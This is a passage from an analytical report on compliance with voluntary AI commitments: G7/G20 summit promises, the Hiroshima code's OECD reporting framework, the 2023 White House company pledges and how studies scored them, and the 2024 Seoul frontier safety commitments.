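The G7 is the closest thing to a small group of governments that could make such a deal. It includes the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, but not China. Its leaders began making promises on AI in 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit, and G20 leaders followed in 2019.

### Counting the promises

Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) lists the AI promises from each G7 summit up to 2025. The table combines his list with scores from the G7 Research Group's compliance reports and adds the Evian summit.

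| Summit | Promises on AI | Scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 1 | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| United States (online), 2020 | 0 | | |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 0 | | |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | 1 | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 48 | 2 | 88% each |
| Evian, 2026 | none on AI in general | | |

Kirton counts 70 promises from the Kananaskis summit, but 22 of them concern quantum technology. The scores exclude promises to close "digital divides", which the group lists under a separate heading.

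The totals depend heavily on how the group splits sentences. At Charlevoix, leaders promised to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals in creating AI, and the group counts that one sentence as three promises. The Kananaskis list includes a statement that leaders "recognize the need to respect intellectual property rights", which would be hard for a government to break because it names no specific action.

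The promises have also shifted away from the risks of AI. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 Charlevoix promises dealt with those risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the 2025 Kananaskis statement on AI. Most of the Kananaskis promises were about helping governments and small businesses use AI, so even full compliance would be little evidence that governments are managing its risks.

### An average of four scores

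Kirton reports that G7 members have complied with their AI promises at an average of 92%, well above the 78% for all subjects. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The average comes from four promises:

- **2018 (75%)**: promote workforce development and reskilling, especially for women and underrepresented groups. This promise comes from a statement on AI but does not mention it.
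- **2019 (100%)**: "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", in order to share research and bring international initiatives together.
- **2021 (94%)**: "aim to rally all partners" around the G7's approach to AI before a conference in Paris that November.
- **2023 (100%)**: have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process.

G7 leaders made 57 AI promises from 2018 to 2024, so these four are 7% of the total. If the group had scored a fifth promise at 50%, the average would have dropped to 84%.

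The promises were also easy to keep. A G7 government could fail to "continue to explore" AI only by stopping its work on AI altogether. The promise that most clearly called for domestic programs received the lowest score. In 2023, all eight members complied as soon as their ministers set up the process, so that year's score reflects a single joint event.

Adding the Apulia score and the two from Kananaskis gives seven scores, which average 91%. Most of the added promises are no more demanding than the others, so the larger sample does not make the average more informative.

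Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* uses a broader category that groups AI with digital policy and quantum technology. It reports a lower average of 74% for the 22 scored promises, slightly below the G7's overall record. That average looks too low, because the lowest yearly score in the chapter is 72% and the scores for 2000, 2023 and 2024 are all 94% or higher. The true figure is probably closer to the G7's overall average than to 92%.

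### What earns full marks

At Apulia in 2024, leaders said they would "work to ensure" that AI promotes inclusiveness and equal opportunities for workers. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, include the scoring guide:

- **+1**: at least four "strong actions" toward inclusive and equal AI-based opportunities at work.
- **0**: one to three strong actions, or several weak ones.
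- **−1**: no strong actions and fewer than four weak ones, or action against the promise.

Strong actions include funding research on how AI will change work, teaching children about AI in school, and supporting AI tools that make workplaces more accessible and efficient. Attending a meeting or voicing support counts as weak. Seven members scored +1 and France scored 0, for an average of 0.88, or 94%.

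The scoring period lasted 11 months, and a large government would probably take four such actions in that time even if its leaders had not gone to Apulia. Analysts did not have to check whether the actions were new or whether anyone's opportunities at work had improved. The same guide defines "ensure" as making something certain to happen, but the scoring requires far less.

Leaders promised only to "work to ensure" the result, so counting their actions matches what they said. The guide also sets one real condition, scoring a government −1 if it promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusiveness. Still, the promise had little or no depth.

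The group scored compliance with two AI promises from Kananaskis, and both reached 88% by June 2026. One was to "sustain investments" in programs that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. A government could keep that promise by leaving its budget unchanged, but van Nieuwstadt and Goheen list Japan and the United States as only partly complying. The other was to adopt AI to help build secure, resilient and affordable energy systems, and Japan and the United Kingdom fell short on it.

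At New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders made an even looser promise to "work together to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gives all 20 members +1, for a score of 100%.

A member needed to both promote international cooperation on AI and advance discussions on governing it. Doing only the first earned 0, and doing neither earned −1. The scoring guide treats governance discussions as a form of cooperation, so one action could satisfy both parts. Spoken support could count, and a government did not have to start anything new.

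The evidence analysts counted for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and a United Nations resolution on AI that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Every G20 country belongs to the UN, so if analysts also counted the resolution for the others, it gave each country a good part of the evidence it needed.

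China, Russia and the United States all kept one AI promise in full while taking very different approaches to AI, so it can't have required much of any of them. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the US government did not attend, only five of the G20 leaders' 195 promises were about AI, and Kirton considers most of the five unambitious.

### Promises with a task, a body and a date

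Some G7 promises on AI are much easier to check. At Hiroshima in May 2023, leaders told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, through a G7 working group and in cooperation with the OECD, to discuss generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) by the end of the year. On October 30, two months early, the leaders published a code of conduct for AI developers, which went beyond the discussions they had asked for.

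At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, G7 leaders asked ministers for "a workplan on AI and energy, before the end of this year". Energy ministers produced the G7 Energy and AI Work Plan in Toronto on October 30 and 31, two months before the deadline.

G7 leaders at Kananaskis also asked ministers to "explore strategic investments" in AI for public services. The request had no deadline or defined result, so nobody can say when ministers have completed it.

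Leaders may not need to set a deadline if the task is clear enough. At Apulia they asked labor ministers for an action plan on AI at work without setting a date, and the Kananaskis statement refers to a finished "2024 G7 Action Plan". Deadlines are also sometimes missed: in 2024 ministers resolved to finish a system for reporting on the Hiroshima code by the end of the year, but the OECD launched it on February 7, 2025, five weeks late.

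Ministers met both of the leaders' AI deadlines early, although the large G20 studies found lower compliance with dated promises. They only had to write a text, which needed neither a new law nor any company's consent. The deadlines were also short, like those associated with high scores in Kirton's 2006 study of finance promises.

Producing the energy work plan achieved little if nobody acts on the 21 further promises it contains, and the leaders did not follow them up the next year. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives Evian an F on energy for AI, measured against a goal that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's own group wrote before the summit. When the group chose which Kananaskis promises to score, it left out the request for the work plan and picked the vaguer promise about adopting AI in energy systems.

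The 2023 request from Hiroshima more likely made a difference. Without it, there would probably be no code that all the G7 members endorsed, with an international organization collecting reports on it. Some other code might still have appeared, since other governments and companies were working on AI commitments that year.

### What Evian added

The leaders who met at Evian in June 2026 had a pressing reason to discuss AI because the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's leading models on June 12, three days before the summit. Anthropic had discovered that its newest Mythos model could overcome the best cybersecurity defenses. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a session on the final day.

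Kirton finds no promises on AI in general among the 172 that G7 leaders made at Evian, though ten concern children's safety online. The leaders did not advance or reaffirm the previous year's 70 promises on AI and quantum technology. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced US models, but they did not turn it into a written promise.

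The count of zero partly reflects how Kirton classifies promises. The G7 leaders' statement on economic growth has a paragraph on frontier AI. It asks finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, and asks a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". Kirton counts every promise in that statement as macroeconomic, but his group had counted the Apulia summit's request to labor ministers as an AI promise.

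Counting these two requests under AI would not change much, because neither has a deadline or calls for a particular result. A single meeting could satisfy the first. By contrast, in 2023, when generative AI had surprised governments, leaders asked for a new process by a set date.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, is more favorable, arguing that the substance of Evian's pledges made up for their small number. He writes that leaders agreed to share data and to use impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. But that wording comes from the G7 leaders' call on children's safety, which says that research on AI's effects on minors "benefits from" these measures. The leaders did promise to work with others to support that research, but this is much narrower than an agreement on evaluating AI models in general.

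The same call contains the Evian promise on AI that is easiest to check. It welcomes the principles on children's safety that ministers adopted earlier in the year, and asks the ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026. It also calls on companies to add default safety settings for children to AI chatbots, but gives no deadline beyond "in a timely manner".

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

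The Hiroshima AI Process has four parts, which *The Gender Code* (2025) lists as an analysis of priority risks and opportunities, guiding principles for everyone involved in AI, a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI, and joint projects. The code asks developers to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after deployment.
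3. Publish what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
4. Share information and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritize research on reducing risks.
9. Prioritize AI that addresses major global problems, such as climate change and disease.
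10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they use.

The code sets no thresholds, deadlines or amounts. Developers decide for themselves which measures are appropriate, much as chemical companies set their own targets under Responsible Care. Eight of the G7's Charlevoix promises were about gender equality, but *The Gender Code* points out that neither the code nor the principles explicitly mention gender.

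In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento made commitments that led the G7's digital working group to ask the OECD for a way to monitor how organizations apply the code, according to the UK government (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer. Companies helped design it, and the OECD lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the members of the task force.

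The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as the first international framework for voluntary public reporting on how organizations manage the risks of advanced AI. The OECD is therefore the body that follows up on the code after the summit.

### Who has reported

The system has run two rounds, with organizations publicly pledging to take part before each one. For the first, Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gives a deadline of April 15, 2025. For the second, OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organizations that pledged to report using a new version of the questionnaire. The public list of reports that the OECD keeps makes it possible to check both sets of pledges:

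| | First round (2025) | Second round (to November 30, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that pledged to report | 13 | more than 50 |
| Of those, how many reported | 13 | about 20 |
| Reports from all organizations | 25 | 35 |

All 13 companies in the first round kept their pledges. The OECD had published 12 of their reports by April 23, 2025, about a week after the deadline, and published Amazon's on October 31.

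In the second round, fewer than two in five organizations on the list of pledges had reported by the end of November 2026. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among those that had not. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi reported without being on the list.

The two rounds differ in ways that probably matter. The first group was a small number of mostly very large companies, and the OECD gave them a deadline. The second included many small French firms, and the OECD only encouraged submissions by September 1, 2026, in time for its next review. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some of the missing ones may still arrive.

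Some organizations have also been slow to report again. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organizations to report at least every 12 months and warns that they may lose their listing if they do not. The launch announcement for version 2.0 only invites them to update their reports annually. Of the 25 organizations in the first round, 16 had reported again by the end of November 2026. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without doing so.

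Some major developers have never reported. Meta, which helped design the questionnaire, and xAI, which makes Grok, do not appear in either round. Mistral AI also helped with the design and pledged to report, but has not done so. No Chinese companies have reported, though the scheme is open only to organizations in certain jurisdictions. None of the 60 reports comes from a company based in Britain or Italy, though Italy held the G7 presidency when the OECD developed the system.

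Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google have reported twice. Most of the other reports have little to do with frontier AI. They come from organizations such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The OECD designed version 2.0 to attract smaller organizations and companies that only use AI, so the growth from 25 reports to 35 does not show that more frontier developers are taking part.

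### What the reports contain and who checks them

CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists seven areas that the original questionnaire covered: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. Organizations answered in their own words.

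OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyzed the first 20 reports on the Hiroshima code in 2025. According to the OECD's summary, one of the main findings was that organizations identify and evaluate risks in very different ways. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributes the variation partly to the loose structure of the questionnaire. He also notes that the companies often cited European Union legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If binding law is driving much of what they report, the Hiroshima code is not solely responsible for it.

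*Unmitigated?* (2026) cites reviewers who found the first reports high-level, inconsistent in scope, and hard to compare or verify. Version 2.0 has a tighter structure, with questions tailored to model developers, application developers and organizations that deploy AI, and it covers newer systems such as AI agents. But *Unmitigated?* points out that it still has no questions about which risks an organization faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any specific risk.

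This makes compliance with the code hard to judge even for a reader who trusts every answer. If a developer reports that it tests its models before release and has a committee review the results, a reader still can't tell whether the tests cover help with cyberattacks or what result would stop a release. *Unmitigated?* recommends that companies report against a fixed list of controls and state which risk each one addresses, so that outsiders can compare companies and follow them over time.

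The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Its staff confirm that each participating organization is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links. The organization attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. Organizations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under a "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process), which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

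The OECD can remove an organization that gave false information or acted contrary to its report. But OECD staff do not assess the substance of reports, so a journalist, researcher or employee would probably have to expose such a case. Losing a listing would do a company little harm unless customers or regulators cared about it. The scheme resembles Responsible Care before that program required outside certification.

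One strength of the system is that, unlike most G7 promises on AI, it continues between summits. Digital ministers reaffirmed their support for it in May 2026, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. The leaders at Evian made no general promises on AI a few weeks later, but the OECD kept collecting reports and published 31 on October 2.

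It is still unclear whether the code has changed how any company handles risks. The best chance to find out is to compare the reports of the 16 organizations that have reported twice and look for practices that appear only in the second. But the questionnaire has changed, so a practice may be missing from the first report only because nobody asked about it. A researcher would also have to rule out other causes, such as European law or the promises that many of the same companies made at the White House and in Seoul.

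## The 2023 White House commitments by AI companies

On July 21, 2023, three months before the G7 published the Hiroshima code, President Joe Biden's administration announced that it had secured similar voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the pledges "an important bridge to government action".

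### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

1. **Red-teaming**: have staff and outside experts try to make major new models misbehave, covering risks such as biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves.
2. **Information sharing**: work toward sharing information on risks with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for this.
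3. **Model weights**: protect unreleased weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a model, from hackers and insiders.
4. **Outside reporting**: reward people who find and report flaws.
5. **Watermarking**: develop ways for users to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated.
6. **Public reporting**: publish what major new models can and can't do, with the results of safety tests.
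7. **Societal risks**: prioritize research on problems such as bias and threats to privacy.
8. **Major challenges**: build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

The July version's promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. A company that never surpassed GPT-4 would have had no models to test or report on. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signers, covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. But its testing promise is weaker, since companies have to look at the listed risks only "where relevant" to the model.

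Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how test results would affect their release decisions. A company could therefore test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

The text also has no deadlines, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies. Even the chemical industry's Responsible Care program required its members to assess themselves once a year.

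### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the first comprehensive check of whether the companies had kept their commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 indicators, and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on each indicator. A company got a 1 only if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes.

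The researchers started with each company's own blog posts, technical reports and policies. They then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the documents it found. They counted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

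Many of the promises were too vague to score as written, so the researchers scoring them had to write their own criteria. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had enough resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection met this criterion.

Two of the four researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117. They call the 75.6% rate substantial agreement, but two people assigning points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two scorers disagreed on about seven judgments per company, so a gap of one indicator, like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic,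 means little. Still, the Toronto researchers who score G7 promises report no test of agreement between scorers.

### The scores

The table groups Wang and colleagues' scores by when each company signed. It also separates members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers.

| Signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Forum members | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
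| July 2023, not a member | Inflection 37% | 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 43% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI system, but the researchers decided this had not taught the public anything about the technology.

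The averages for the eight commitments vary even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Major challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Outside reporting | 2 | 34% |
| Model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Counting each commitment equally, instead of each indicator, would lower the overall average to 49%.

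The paper gives two averages for the commitment on model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored 0% on this commitment but the charts show at 100%. The average is 16.7% with the first score and 22.9% with the second. The lower figure fits the rest of the text better, because the text gives Palantir 11 of 30 indicators overall (37%), while the charts give it 14. Model weights have the lowest average either way, and the overall average changes by less than a percentage point.

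### Easy passes and strict readings

The watermarking score is high partly because eight of the 16 companies did not develop models that produce audio or images. Wang and colleagues gave each of these companies the full four points by default, or 32 of the 256 points awarded in the study. Anthropic, for example, got four of its 24 points this way. Without the default points, companies met 50% of the remaining indicators, compared with 53% overall.

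The eight companies that did develop such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of them help run the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a technical standard for recording where a piece of content came from. The coalition was founded in 2021, so these companies had started on the problem before the White House asked them. Apple also had such models but scored 0%.

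The score for outside reporting is probably too low. The companies promised either to set up bounties or prizes for people who find flaws in their AI systems or to include those systems in existing bug bounty programs. The researchers scored these alternatives as two separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each got 50% for doing one of them, even though that fulfilled the promise. Giving full marks for either option would raise the average from 34% to 50%.

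For information sharing, the result depends on how much one thinks the companies promised. The four indicators came out as follows:

- **Joined a forum for sharing information**: 16 companies.
- **Shared non-public information with other companies**: nine.
- **Belonged to a forum that shares information on risks**: seven.
- **Shared non-public information with government**: two.

Together, the 16 companies earned 34 of 64 possible points, or 53%. All 16 earned the first point by joining a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had set up. Membership did not earn the last point, because the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, by signing agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Testifying to Congress or selling AI to federal agencies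 did not count.

The companies had promised only to "work toward" sharing information and to establish or join a forum that "can facilitate" it. On a literal reading, joining the consortium was nearly enough to keep the promise, and all 16 companies complied. If the promise was meant to inform the government of dangerous abilities that the public doesn't know about, two companies complied.

Public reporting was similarly split. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said in September 2024 that the companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report on testing and performance with each major new system (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). He was right about performance, since all 16 companies published what their models could do, which is also good advertising. But only five published safety evaluations, and only five published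 adversarial testing results.

### Why early signers and Forum members scored higher

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September (43% using the scores listed in the text). These are nearly the same comparison, since all six Forum members signed in July. Only Inflection can help separate Forum membership from signing date, because it signed in July but never joined the Forum. It scored 37%, below the September average, but it is a weak test case because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

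Forum membership directly raises a company's score, because the researchers largely used it as evidence for two information-sharing indicators. Without those two, the gap between members and non-members shrinks only from about 34 points to about 30. The Forum's technical reports, which are partly meant to help companies keep their voluntary commitments, may also have helped. Its four founders scored higher than Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, but the founders may have cared more about safety practices to begin with.

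Another possible explanation is that the July companies had more time. Wang and colleagues doubt this because the September companies still had over 15 months to publish something. They think it more likely that the July companies already worked in ways that fit the commitments.

The evidence mostly suggests that the companies pledged what they were already doing or planning. When the White House announced the deal, the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models and that several already published some information about them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum only five days after the announcement, so they must have planned it beforehand. Their talks with the White House may have prompted this plan, in which case the pledges had some effect before anyone signed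 them.

The commitments also best fit companies that build frontier models. Wang and colleagues note that extra security for model weights makes little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. A company's score therefore partly depends on how closely it resembles OpenAI or Anthropic.

The study can't show how much the pledges changed company behavior, because its standard query covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before anyone signed. A company could therefore earn a point for a practice it adopted that spring. Scoring the same 30 indicators as of June 2023 would give a baseline, but this would be hard because companies often remove old documents from their websites. For future pledges, the researchers suggest a simpler solution, in which each company reports after six months on what it has done about each promise.

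### Does silence mean a broken promise?

The main objection to the study is that it counts anything a company does not disclose as a failure. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they were doing. They also have good reasons to keep some of it secret, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

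The researchers accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public and say they support transparency. Using only the companies' own documents also gives each company control over its score. On model weights, the researchers note that at least one company has published evidence for each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without endangering their security.

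This is a good argument that companies should disclose more, but a score of 0 isn't evidence of a broken promise. The low score for model weights is the hardest to interpret. Google told Miller that it was applying a security framework to its AI work, and it may well be protecting its weights better than its 33% score suggests. The 17% average shows that the public can't check this commitment, but it is weak evidence of how safe the weights are.

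A company can score 0 even if it discloses some information. Adobe red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but did not get the point for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks the tests covered.

The scores can also be too high, since the researchers took companies' descriptions of themselves at face value. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that an OpenAI whistleblower had told the *Washington Post* that the company rushed GPT-4o's internal testing into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The study excluded press reports, so the whistleblower's account could not affect the score.

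Companies did not lose points for contradictory behavior either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. On the Toronto scale, by contrast, a government that acts against its promise can get −1.

The 53% is a reasonable measure of how much of the companies' conduct an outsider could confirm at the end of 2024, but the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

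### The companies' own accounts

In July 2024, a year after the first signing, *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signers, and all but Inflection explained how they had addressed each commitment. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting.

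The same six companies gave Miller similar accounts that November, while Inflection sent a general statement. Google described its watermarking tool, SynthID. Anthropic said that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested its latest model before release and shared the results with its US counterpart. None of the companies used the word "audit" in their updates.

Some companies cited evidence that does not show they kept their commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but that is different from sharing non-public information about risks. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without saying that the program covers its AI systems.

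Independent critics complained instead that companies were keeping promises too weak to matter. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments. He said the bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta met the wording of the commitments but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

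Stein-Perlman thought some promises had been broken. He said OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models, although OpenAI got full marks for outside reporting in the later study. The program may have changed in between, or the two assessments may have used different standards. He also said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments list. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities.

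### After the change of administration

The commitments were supposed to be a bridge to government action such as Biden's executive order on AI, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Nobody withdrew the commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and Congress has not passed such a law, so by their own terms the commitments probably still apply. But the text doesn't specify whose regulations count, and a company could argue that the European Union's AI Act has replaced them.

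The Trump administration negotiated new commitments instead of building on these. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. All of these companies except SpaceX had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had also signed in 2023 but did not sign the new commitment.

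The companies promised internal controls on their models, staff with enough power to oversee them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the deal "morally binding" but the government announced no way to enforce it. Trump also suggested that a committee of about 10 people would watch over it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

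The September text had no dates, but the White House added some on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

- **By December 31, 2026**: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027**: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

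These promises are much easier to check than the ones from 2023, provided the companies announce what they have done. But they include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any models. The auditors' reports also go to a committee of the company's own board.

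## The 2024 Seoul commitments by AI companies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made stricter promises than the White House commitments, which the first companies had signed ten months earlier. Several of the companies were based outside the United States, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, in China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that this brought the total to 20, including three Chinese companies.

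### What the companies promised

The document, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, repeats most of the White House list and adds eight numbered paragraphs. They contain four main promises:

- **Framework**: publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit.
- **Thresholds**: define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose it, and give examples.
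- **Stopping**: "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company can't keep its risks below the thresholds.
- **Openness**: tell the public how the company is carrying out the other promises, except where that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information.

The commitments set a deadline only for publishing a safety framework. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, though according to a footnote it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The commitments do not assign anyone to monitor the companies or set a penalty for falling short.

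The commitments also allow the companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs to "evolve in the future", as long as the companies publish updates with their reasons. Read literally, this lets a company abandon the promise to stop without breaking the commitments.

### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists these documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In early 2025, the list included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

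METR does not score companies, and the Toronto groups score only governments, but the three-point scale is easy to apply to METR's list. Twelve companies get +1, IBM and Samsung get 0, and six get −1:

(12 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 6 × −1) ÷ 20 = +0.30

The Toronto formula converts this to 65%, below the G7's 78% average, even though publishing a document is easier than much of what G7 leaders promise.

Most of the frameworks arrived shortly before the deadline. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* reproduces METR's list, which dates Meta's framework to February 3, 2025, and Microsoft's to February 8. Only xAI's timing is in doubt. The draft that METR linked to has February 20 in its file name, ten days after the summit opened, though xAI may have posted an earlier copy.

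The timing is good evidence that the pledge had an effect. When the companies signed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had comparable plans, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from that week. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025. METR's March 2025 list already included all 12, so at least seven must have come out in the first three months of the year. Some of these companies would probably have written a framework eventually, but it is hard to see why so many would have finished in the same few weeks without the pledge. The pledge explains less about Nvidia and Magic, which signed three days before the deadline and may already have had their frameworks ready.

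The companies that missed the deadline did not catch up. In December 2025 METR still listed the same six without a framework, although xAI had by then replaced its draft with a final version. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) count eight signatories without a framework, including all three from China. The two counts match if IBM and Samsung are treated as having none. Most governments that missed the North Sea phosphorus target reached it within five years, but they had to report their progress to one another, while nobody was responsible for following up with the AI companies.

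Some of the six could argue that the commitments did not apply to them, because the text covers only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Inflection, for example, was unlikely to build such a model because Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before it signed. But all six signed a promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and none is known to have asked for an exemption.

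### Stricter ways of scoring

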